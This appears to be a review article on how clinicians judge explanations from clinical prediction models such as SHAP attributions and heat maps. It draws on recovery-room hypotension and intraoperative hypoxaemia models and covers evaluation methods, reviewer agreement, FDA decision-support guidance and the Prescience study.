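# How clinicians judge AI explanations, and whether explanations improve trust and decisions

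## Clinical prediction models and the explanations shown to clinicians

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, such as readmission within a month or a fall in blood pressure after an operation. Clinicians usually meet these models inside a decision-support system, which is software that gives them a prediction, alert or recommendation about a patient. Many of the better models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers often add an explanation, typically a short list of the factors behind the prediction, and ask clinicians whether those factors make sense for the patient. They hope that clinicians will then follow the model's good predictions and overrule its bad ones. An experiment that shows the prediction and explanation only together cannot separate their effects.

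### From patient record to risk score

The running example here is low blood pressure (hypotension) in the recovery room. In *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2022) used records from two University of Washington hospitals to build a model that predicts it. Recovery-room staff there typically recorded a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes, so a warning at the end of surgery could lead them to measure it more often or have fluids ready.

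The model uses inputs familiar to anaesthetists: age, sex, type of operation, other illnesses, drugs received, estimated blood loss, and blood pressure. The developers summarised the blood pressure readings separately for the periods before the first incision, during the operation, and while the patient was waking up. The model is a gradient-boosted tree model, which is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It produces a single probability as the patient leaves the operating theatre.

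Palla and colleagues counted a patient as hypotensive after one reading of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg in the first six hours of recovery, and 12% of 104,875 procedures met that definition. Patients whose staff prevented a fall in pressure counted as having had no event, so the predicted probability is the risk of hypotension that nobody anticipated or managed. A clinician who takes it to measure the fragility of the patient's circulation misreads it slightly and may find the factors odd without good reason.

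The model reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the most recent 17,029 procedures, which the developers had kept out of training. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the risks badly wrong. AUROC also doesn't determine how many alarms will be false, which depends on where the hospital sets the threshold and how common the event is. For a recovery room that receives 44 patients a day, six of whom become hypotensive, Palla and colleagues calculated that one reasonable threshold would flag 11 patients, including four of the six. The model's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would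 be about a third.

Recent figures are similar. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a model trained on patients with type 2 diabetes in Wuhan. The model reached an AUROC of 0.85 on later patients at the same hospital and 0.82 at a second hospital.

### What appears beside the score

Palla and colleagues' tool showed the risk together with the five inputs that had contributed most to it. This kind of explanation, called an attribution, gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered one prediction. Attributions are usually computed with SHAP, which is explained in the next part. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for surgical outcomes, found that only 56 of its studies (29.5%) used any explanation method, and that 26 of those 56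 used SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP is the dominant method in anaesthesia. Researchers also average attributions over thousands of patients to see which inputs most affect a model's predictions in general, but a clinician treating one patient needs the attributions for that patient.

For an image or a signal, the attribution is a heat map that colours the regions that counted most. Grad-CAM, a common technique, measures how strongly the score responds to activity in each part of a neural network's internal map of the image. Wang and colleagues describe its use on facial photographs to predict a difficult airway, on ultrasound, and on brain-wave recordings converted to images. A heat map can expose a bad model, for example by highlighting a stray marking on the film. But it shows only which regions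 mattered, so if it highlights the lower left lung, a clinician can't tell from it whether the density, the edge or the texture there affected the score.

Some systems explain a prediction by retrieving similar past patients and showing what happened to them. For example, a system might show twenty people who had the same operation and similar blood pressures, seven of whom became hypotensive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a tool of this sort for chronic lung disease, which compares a patient's daily step count with those of people of similar age and disease severity. The format is natural for clinicians because they reason from cases all the time. Its weakness is that a developer has to choose how to measure similarity, and that measure may not match what the prediction model responds to.

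In the newest kind of explanation, a language model states reasons for the prediction in prose. Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence or two may suit a busy anaesthetist better than a chart. However, a language model can draw on anything in its prompt, including facts the prediction model never used. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) excluded texts containing words such as "survived" and "expired" before scoring, because an explanation of a forecast should not mention the outcome.

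There are other formats, among them confidence ratings and counterfactuals, which show an altered case that would have received a different prediction.

Explanations of these kinds are usually post hoc, meaning they are added to a finished model. The alternative is a model that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score. If a tree contains the rule "lowest pressure under 60 and blood loss over 500 ml: risk 36%", that rule is how the model produced the number, so no further explanation is necessary, although the prediction may still be wrong for the patient. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, likewise states that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a second, simpler model to approximate it. The approximation can misdescribe the original model, and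 *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 article in *Critical Care*, warns that it may even use different features.

The usual reason for not using readable models everywhere is that they may be less accurate. Wang and colleagues put the possible loss at 5–10% of discrimination, but they also cite several recent anaesthesia studies in which a penalised logistic regression (a weighted sum of a few inputs, turned into a probability) matched or came close to complex models. They also describe a compromise in which the complex model makes the prediction and the clinician sees a simplified regression. The regression is readable, but it is still a post hoc explanation of the complex model's prediction.

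### The Shapley calculation

SHAP borrows from a problem in the theory of cooperative games that Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953: several players win a sum together, so how much should each receive? Here the players are the inputs, and the sum is the gap between this patient's prediction and the prediction the model would give knowing nothing about the patient. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

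$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time.

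For example, a model might predict risk from two inputs, blood loss and low pressure during surgery. The predicted risk is 12% when neither input is known, 16% with blood loss alone, 22% with low pressure alone, and 36% with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Low pressure adds | Blood loss adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, then blood loss | 10 points (12 to 22) | 14 points (22 to 36) |
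| Blood loss, then pressure | 20 points (16 to 36) | 4 points (12 to 16) |
| Average | 15 points | 9 points |

Low pressure receives 15 points and blood loss 9, which add up to the 24-point rise from 12% to 36%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that the Shapley formula is the only additive rule with this property and two others. The other two are that an absent input receives nothing, and that an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

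Low pressure alone adds 10 points, and blood loss alone adds 4. When a patient has both, the combination adds another 10, which the formula splits equally between the two inputs. A clinician who sees "low pressure +15, blood loss +9" cannot tell that 10 of the 24 points came from the combination, which might be the most interesting fact about the case for an anaesthetist.

Calculating a prediction "with no inputs known" also requires a decision about how to fill in the missing values, because most models cannot run without them. For blood pressure, the software can draw values at random from all patients, or only from patients who bled as much as this one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and blood loss and blood pressure are not. Patients who bled heavily more often had low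 pressure, so the second method would tend to give a higher figure for blood loss alone. Suppose it gave 20% instead of 16% and left the other three figures as they were. Low pressure would then receive 13 points and blood loss 11, even though the patient, the model and the 36% were unchanged.

Calculating Shapley values exactly can also take too much computation. Twenty-five inputs have more than 33 million subsets, so in practice software relies on shortcuts. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared 24 algorithms, which differ both in how they remove an input and in how they estimate the result, so "We used SHAP" does not fully describe the method.

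Palla and colleagues computed their attributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the event happens to the probability that it does not. The same change in log-odds can mean different changes in percentage points. A rise of 0.5 takes a 12% risk to about 18%, but a 50% risk to about 62%.

### An attribution describes the model

The 9 points for blood loss mean that the value in the blood-loss field raised this model's output, compared with an average patient. They do not mean that the bleeding causes 9 points of this patient's risk, or that preventing it would have lowered the risk by 9 points. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction between a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone intervened on the factor, and the associations that most attribution methods compute.

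This matters in medicine because so many model inputs record what clinicians did. *Machine learning prediction of adverse events during minutes 15–30 of recovery* (2026), a study of patients waking from sedation, found that one of the main factors in its model was the use of metaraminol, a drug that staff give to raise blood pressure when it is already low. Withholding the drug because it appears on a list of risk factors would be a serious mistake, and the study warns against reading its factors as causes or as treatment advice. The *Critical Care* article describes a starker case, an intensive-care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted death.

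The two recovery-room models rank intraoperative blood loss very differently. It is the top factor in Gao and colleagues' model but ranks 21st in Palla and colleagues' Seattle model, far below type of operation and sex. Bleeding probably does not matter that much less in Seattle. The patients and the definitions of hypotension differ, but the choice of inputs must also account for some of the gap. Fifteen of the 25 highest-ranked inputs in the Seattle model are summaries of arm-cuff blood pressure (such as the lowest, mean and trend for each phase), so the credit for blood pressure is split among them. Wang and colleagues caution that SHAP can divide credit almost arbitrarily when inputs overlap like this.

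The baseline risk from which an explanation starts also differs between hospitals. About 22% of patients at Gao and colleagues' second hospital became hypotensive, compared with 12% in Seattle. For a predicted risk of 22%, an explanation would have to account for ten percentage points above the baseline in Seattle and roughly none at the second hospital.

### Plausible, faithful, helpful

People who ask whether an explanation is "good" may mean any of three things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

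An explanation can be plausible, faithful or helpful, and each quality is tested differently. A plausible explanation agrees with what a domain expert believes or finds convincing. Almost any anaesthetist would find low blood pressure and blood loss plausible, for example. A faithful explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Clinicians can't judge this from experience because it depends on the model's workings, so researchers use methods such as altering an input and recording how far the prediction moves. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare the decisions of clinicians who saw the prediction with its explanation and clinicians who saw the prediction alone. The difference is the added effect of the explanation.

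In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA (2025) use nearly the same division, but call the parts plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They add consistency, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their demonstration shows that plausibility depends only loosely on the model. They trained one program to find lesions in synthetic mammograms, where the exact position of each lesion was known, and drew heat maps for it by two methods. One method's maps matched the lesions far better than the other's, although both methods were applied to the same program, so a radiologist rating the maps would partly be rating the method used to draw them.

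An explanation can also seem clinically wrong but describe the model accurately. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) examined models that predict deterioration on hospital wards and found that the number of vital-sign recordings was among the top five factors. That number is not a physiological sign of deterioration, but nurses check more often on patients who worry them, so a model may well use it as a predictor.

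Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia that tested whether adding explanations to a model improved patient outcomes compared with using the same model alone.

When researchers don't measure patient outcomes, they usually measure trust or reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which they measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is how far a clinician's judgement moves towards the system's output. An anaesthetist who puts the risk at 20%, sees the model's 36% and revises to 30% has relied on it considerably, even if they later report little trust in it. More trust or reliance is not in itself an improvement. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is better than one's own judgement and not when it is worse. The typical failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong.

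### Independent review in US law

In the United States, whether software is legally a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can examine the reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision without directing it, and must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, subject to FDA oversight.

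FDA explains how it currently interprets the review criterion in guidance issued on 29 January 2026, which is nonbinding but shows how the agency intends to act. FDA recommends that developers satisfy the criterion by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and giving the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. It does not ask for SHAP or any other particular method. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the clinician gets no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations", which an attribution is supposed to provide.

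FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review criterion even if it explains its output, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias increases when decisions are urgent. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), observed that the agency had moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and had still not settled which decisions count as time-critical. FDA's examples of devices include software that reads hourly pulse and oxygen measurements and alerts staff to a deteriorating patient. A recovery-room model that uses repeated pressure readings and calls for action within the hour would probably be a device too, however clear its list of factors. FDA is more lenient toward a tool that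 estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, where the clinician has time to read the reasons and disagree.

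## How clinicians are asked to judge an explanation

FDA's review criterion concerns a clinician who is treating a patient. Developers usually run a version of that review much earlier. They show clinicians past or invented cases with the model's explanations and ask whether the explanations make sense. The developers choose the cases, which part of the record reviewers see, what question reviewers answer and how the answers are scored. These choices affect the result so much that "clinicians found the explanations plausible" means little on its own.

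### Choosing the cases and the record

A developer can pick a few cases in which the explanation looks good. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes this as a common strategy in a field with no agreed way of evaluating explanations. A random sample is more informative because it resembles the patients the model will be used on. Palla and colleagues drew a random sample of 192 cases for the anaesthetists who tested their recovery-room model. But random samples contain few of the patients who matter most. At the 12% rate in their data, 192 cases would include only about 23 patients who became hypotensive.

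Other researchers deliberately select high-risk patients. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They took five patients at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, changed some values to raise the risk further, and had an expert clinician confirm that the resulting cases were realistic and looked high-risk. A high score was reasonable in every case, so the study can't show how clinicians respond to the explanation of a false alarm.

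Reviewers also need a record to check the explanation against. Brown and colleagues gave their reviewers a table of 13 of the model's 55 inputs, and included an input only if one of the study's explanations used it. A nurse who would have pointed to one of the other 42 could not, so the clinicians' choices were bound to resemble the model's to some extent.

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist judged each patient's risk from the last two clinical notes, then judged it again after reading the model's explanation of the same notes. Because the doctor and the model had the same evidence, any disagreement between them must have come from how they interpreted it.

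### What reviewers do

Most panels rate finished explanations. For *TRIAGE* (2026), for example, two clinicians scored written reasons for 30 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings measure plausibility directly, but they depend heavily on what the reviewer has already seen and how the question is worded. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images, each shown with the model's prediction and explanation, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. Agreement averaged 96.9%, but this probably overstates the match, because the staff could see the model's answer and reasons while considering what their own reasons would have been.

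Clinicians' ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), the experts rated explanations fairly well for plausibility, but most gave low scores when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. Doctors commit themselves to an explanation much more by using it to justify a diagnosis than by agreeing that its list of factors is reasonable.

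In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital clinicians compared pairs of written explanations on several qualities, including faithfulness. Reviewers cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful, so their answers show only which one seemed more faithful. The paper assessed plausibility without reviewers, by checking whether the highest-scoring measurements were ones that SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, counts as severe.

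A stricter design has clinicians list the important factors before they see the model's, so the explanation cannot influence their answers. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of sepsis predictions in which physicians ranked the key features before seeing an explanation from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for cases similar to one patient's. LIME matched the physicians on at least two features in 69% of cases.

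It measures overlap, which differs from plausibility because a physician might forget a factor but accept it at once on seeing it. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match, for example when an anaesthetist writes "low blood pressure" and the model lists the lowest cuff reading before incision.

Brown and colleagues let clinicians revise their top five features after each explanation. On average, clinicians changed the rank of 0.81 features after an attribution, 0.68 after an if-then rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. These numbers measure how much the explanations influenced clinicians, but the study had no correct ranking to compare with, so the revised lists may have been better or worse than the originals.

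Researchers can also compare rankings of the inputs for the model as a whole. In *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), a clinician rated how relevant each input was to outcomes after a kidney transplant, and the researchers compared the ratings with average SHAP values. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 for loss of the transplant, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death. The paper calls the 0.62 correlation "substantial alignment", but only one clinician gave ratings, and the comparison does not show whether the explanation for any particular patient was sensible.

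For images, an expert usually outlines the abnormality and software compares the outline with the heat map. The simplest score counts a hit if the hottest point on the map lies inside the outline. Another score, intersection over union, divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together. If the outline covers 100 pixels, the map's highlighted region covers 200, and they share 50, the score is 50/250, or 0.2, though the same map may count as a hit.

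A heat map has no edges, so researchers also have to decide how hot a pixel must be to count as highlighted. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which describes a chest X-ray system, tuned a separate cut-off for each disease to maximize the overlap on a validation set. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) set the cut-off with a standard formula. It also scored radiologists' own marks against the same reference regions, which is sensible because even a competent human won't reproduce another's outline exactly. The choice of overlap formula can make human markings score much worse. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), they passed the paper's test in seven of eight comparisons under intersection over union, but in only four of eight when the formula divided by the area of the predicted box alone.

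*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking instead of outlines. Each radiologist's gaze map correlated with the average of the others at 0.63. Correcting for the general tendency to look at the middle of the film reduced the correlation to 0.03. A heat map could therefore get a fairly good uncorrected score just by highlighting the centre.

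Comparing a heat map with experts' outlines or gaze measures whether it highlights the places where they see disease or look for it. Doctors tend to want the same thing from a heat map. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* found that most of the doctors in the study preferred maps that fit the lesion more closely. The paper argues against this criterion because a map is supposed to explain why the model made its prediction rather than locate the polyp.

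The remaining design tests whether people can predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used two versions of this test. In one, participants saw an input with an explanation and predicted the output. In the other, they saw an input, the output and an explanation, then predicted what the model would do after a change to the input. The tasks used ordinary text and tables of data, not patient records. The explanation method LIME improved both kinds of prediction for the tables, but no method clearly improved both for text.

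Such a test measures whether the explanation gives people a usable understanding of the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) warns that an explanation may give away the answer. Anyone who reads "The risk is high because she bled heavily" already knows the model's output. It is better to ask about an altered case, such as what the model would have predicted if the same patient had lost 200 ml of blood instead of 900. The paper also notes that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, though no human could use them to predict anything.

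### Scoring against a diagnostic guideline

A panel that judges one case at a time can miss a fault common to all of them. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) avoided this by scoring explanations of electrocardiograms in bulk. Cardiology guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat doctors should inspect for a given condition. For myocardial ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), it is the ST segment, a nearly flat stretch after the main spike. For atrioventricular block, it is the PR interval before the spike, and for right and left bundle branch block, it is the spike itself, the QRS complex. Two board-certified cardiologists set the exact boundaries of these parts.

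The researchers trained one model per condition and applied 13 attribution methods to each. They rescaled every heartbeat to 500 time steps and added up the positive attribution over all beats and all 12 leads. Coverage, $C$, is the percentage of that total inside the guideline region. A wide region catches more attribution by luck, so they also compared coverage with that of random noise:

$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C-C_{\text{random}}}{100-C_{\text{random}}}\times 100$$

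Normalised coverage is 0 at chance and 100 when perfect. For ischaemia, random noise put 38.1% of its attribution in the ST segment, which is the chance level. LRP-ε, which passes the model's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, put only 4.6% there, a normalised coverage of −54. A variant that uses the sign of the signal but ignores its size put 63.8% there, a normalised coverage of 41.5.

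Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, scored 93.6% coverage for left bundle branch block and 14.7% for ischaemia. This happens because many of these methods assign more importance to taller parts of the signal. They look excellent when the diagnosis depends on the spike, so a cardiologist who reviewed only bundle branch blocks would have approved them, but they miss the flat segment that matters in ischaemia.

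Gumpfer and colleagues analysed only true positives, patients with the condition whom the model flagged. The guideline region is where evidence for the disease should appear, so it is a reasonable standard only when the disease is present and the model has detected it. The guideline doesn't specify what an explanation should highlight for a healthy patient whom the model wrongly flags. They acknowledge that the method therefore can't detect a model that is right for the wrong reasons on patients without the condition.

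Gumpfer and colleagues also make no claim about faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model uses. Low coverage could mean that the model doesn't use the ST segment or that the attribution method fails to show that it does. High coverage could come from a method that highlights a region the model doesn't use. They decided against testing faithfulness by altering the input, because an altered electrocardiogram may no longer look like one from a real heart, and the model might react to that. They do firmly conclude that two methods can't both describe the model accurately when, for the same model and recordings, one puts 4.6% of the attribution in the ST segment and the other puts 63.8% there.

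The guideline regions mark only the time within the beat, so a method gets full credit for highlighting the right moment even in an uninformative lead. The exact boundaries seem to matter less, since moving them by up to 10 time steps left the ranking of the methods broadly the same.

### Agreement between reviewers

Guidelines rarely settle the matter so neatly, and most studies depend on reviewers who disagree with one another. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two people who call nearly everything plausible will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

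$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave as many "plausible" verdicts as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 explanations as follows.

| | B: plausible | B: implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
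| A: plausible | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: implausible | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each calls 80% plausible, so if they gave verdicts at random at that rate, both would say "plausible" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "implausible" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Expected agreement by chance is 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the number of disagreements. If both reviewers had called 40 explanations plausible and another 40 implausible, with the same 20 disagreements split evenly, kappa would have been 0.6 instead of 0.375. The lower value still matters if the review is meant to catch bad explanations, because the reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 30 explanations that at least one of them called implausible.

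In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), three dermatologists scored explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness (how accurate the explanation was for the skin image) and informativeness (how much it could support a diagnosis). Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, which the paper describes as fair to moderate. The 0.37 doesn't imply raw agreement near 80%, because five possible scores leave more room to disagree than two. Ordinary Fleiss' kappa also counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so it can understate agreement between reviewers who differ only slightly.

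To get a single rating of each explanation for an experiment on diagnosis, Xu and colleagues averaged the three dermatologists' scores on each scale and counted an explanation as high quality if both averages were at least 3. Averaging can hide disagreement, because scores of 2, 2 and 5 average 3 and so meet the threshold on a scale even though two of the three dermatologists scored the explanation below the midpoint.

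Another option is to drop the cases on which people disagree. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* did this for its comparison with human readers, keeping the 1,294 findings that both sets of annotators had marked and discarding 40 that only one set had marked. According to the paper, this made the task easier for the humans than for the models. Publishing the separate scores would avoid both problems and let readers see which explanations the panel disagreed on.

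### Sources of bias

Clinicians who know the outcome may judge an explanation differently, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An anaesthetist who has read that the patient's blood pressure collapsed is likely to find a list of risk factors convincing, but might have dismissed the same list had the patient been fine. For *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (2026), thoracic surgeons predicted complications from preoperative facts alone and wrote brief reasons, which the researchers later used as a reference for the model's explanations. Hiding the outcome can also keep clinicians from rejecting a good explanation because the record counts the prediction as wrong. In one such case, the endocrinologist agreed with the model, and the paper suggests that the disease may have appeared later than the record showed.

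Seeing the prediction first is harder to avoid, because an explanation usually reveals it. Brown and colleagues told clinicians that the model had flagged each patient as high-risk before asking for their top five factors. The task then became finding reasons for a high score, and a physician who thought the patient was stable had nowhere to say so. Order can affect diagnosis too. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong. The endocrinologist committed to a judgement before reading each explanation and never changed it afterwards. The paper presents this as a sign that the explanations weren't unduly persuasive, but with one doctor and a handful of cases, it could equally mean that they weren't much use.

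Reviews limited to correct predictions leave out the cases in which a clinician most needs help. The recovery-room model gives 11 warnings a day, of which four are correct, so a review of true positives alone would ignore the explanations for the seven false alarms. Including errors makes heat maps harder to score, because a false positive has no diseased region for the map to overlap with. *MedicalPatchNet* counts false positives in its overlap score, so the score partly measures the model's accuracy.

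Panels are also small. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 clinical evaluations and found that samples typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* used five, all from one institution, and sensibly treats its mean scores of 3.60 to 4.60 only as a source of hypotheses. In a panel of five, one person giving a 5 instead of a 2 raises the mean by 0.6. Adding cases only partly helps, because the 162 answers from nine staff judging 18 images still reflect the opinions of only nine people.

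Finally, a record leaves out much of what a clinician would notice at the bedside. An anaesthetist in the recovery room can see that a patient is pale or that a drain is filling with blood, and may accept an explanation that looks odd from the record alone, or reject one that looks fine. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* restored some of this information in a simulated intensive care unit, where physicians reviewed data, examined a mannequin and dealt with an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six cases, whereas each anaesthetist in Palla and colleagues' study judged 192 on a screen.

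### How often researchers ask anyone

These problems don't arise in most papers on explainable AI, because most don't test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people. Some of the 128 used just two or three experts, and 13 didn't report how many people took part.

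The 0.7% is surely too low. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, so a study that mentioned its panel of doctors only in the methods section counted as having none. They also didn't count comparisons of explanations with human annotations, which excludes most work on heat maps and outlines. They argue that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

Other reviews have found higher figures. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, cite a review of more than 300 papers in which 20% evaluated explanations with users, and another of 512 articles in which almost 60% had no evaluation and 8% had a qualitative one with domain experts. Within medicine, *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 18 of 62 studies explicitly reported validation through physician feedback. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental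 imaging* found that clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of 61 studies (45.9%), and that 16 (26.2%) included a structured study of human readers. Such evaluations may be more common in medicine than in the field as a whole, although the reviews define evaluation differently.

The existing clinical evaluations are suspiciously positive. Gambetti and colleagues classed clinicians' reactions as positive in 20 of the 31 studies they reviewed, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

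## What happened when anaesthesiologists reviewed predictions and explanations

Some anaesthesia researchers have measured how accurately clinicians predicted what would happen to a patient, with and without a model's help, rather than asking them for ratings. Two overlapping teams at the University of Washington did this with recorded operations replayed on a screen. A group in St Louis then did it on a much larger scale, with patients who were in surgery at the time, and found less benefit.

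### The Prescience experiment

During general anaesthesia, a monitor shows the patient's blood oxygen continuously but registers a fall only after it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes Prescience, a system that tries to predict low blood oxygen (hypoxaemia) early enough for the anaesthesiologist to prevent it. The team used records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals and counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia. Prescience makes one prediction for the whole operation at the start of surgery, then further predictions during it, each covering the next five minutes.

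The display gives the risk as a multiple of the typical odds and splits that multiple into factors. In the paper's example, the odds are 2.4 times the typical value. A high body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath) by 1.4 and all remaining factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. The factors multiply because the attributions add up in log-odds, and converting a sum of log-odds to odds gives a product. The main practical argument for showing the breakdown as well as the 2.4 is that an anaesthesiologist can immediately change the tidal volume but not the body mass index.

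Five practising anaesthesiologists reviewed replayed patient records in a web browser. In 198 tasks set at the start of surgery and 523 set during it, they estimated the patient's risk relative to a normal, acceptable level (for example, 3.4 meant 3.4 times the normal risk). Lundberg and colleagues split the tasks into two halves. Each anaesthesiologist used Prescience for one half and had only the patient's record for the other, so nobody judged the same case twice.

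The anaesthesiologists predicted much more accurately with Prescience's help. Their average AUROC was 0.60 without help and 0.76 with it for predictions at the start of surgery, and 0.66 and 0.78 for predictions about the next five minutes. Prescience alone scored higher, at 0.83 and 0.81 respectively.

The experienced doctors' AUROC of 0.60 is not far above guessing, but they were working from a web page, without the patient in front of them. Hypoxaemia was also more common than usual in these cases, occurring in about half of the procedures in the first set and about a third of the five-minute windows in the second. Adding extra events does not in itself change an AUROC, but seeing hypoxaemia so often may have changed how the doctors judged the cases.

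A more serious weakness is that the study tested only five doctors. Lundberg and colleagues calculated their P-values (all below 0.0001 for the benefit of assistance) by resampling the cases, which accounts for variation between cases but not between anaesthesiologists. The five were also probably not typical. The paper's contributions statement credits five co-authors with performing the anaesthesiologist experiments and providing the survey data, so they were apparently the test subjects. They could hardly have faked a better ranking of outcomes they didn't know, but they may have been more willing than most colleagues to accept Prescience's predictions.

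Because the anaesthesiologists did worse with Prescience than Prescience did alone, Lundberg and colleagues concluded that a doctor who departs from its prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. That goes a little further than the AUROCs support. The doctors' changes did make the ranking of patients worse overall, but a few large errors could have done that even if most changes were sensible. Doctors may also have lowered the score by using the scale inconsistently, answering 2 for one patient and 3 for another they thought equally at risk.

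The paper's best-known estimate is that Prescience could help anaesthesiologists anticipate 30% of hypoxaemic events instead of an assumed 15%, or about 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. The paper adds that many of these events may be preventable, because about 20% of the model's prediction is based on drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls. But this reasoning treats attributions as causes, and the anaesthesiologist may have chosen a setting because the patient was already doing badly.

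### Comparing the model's factors with the doctors' own

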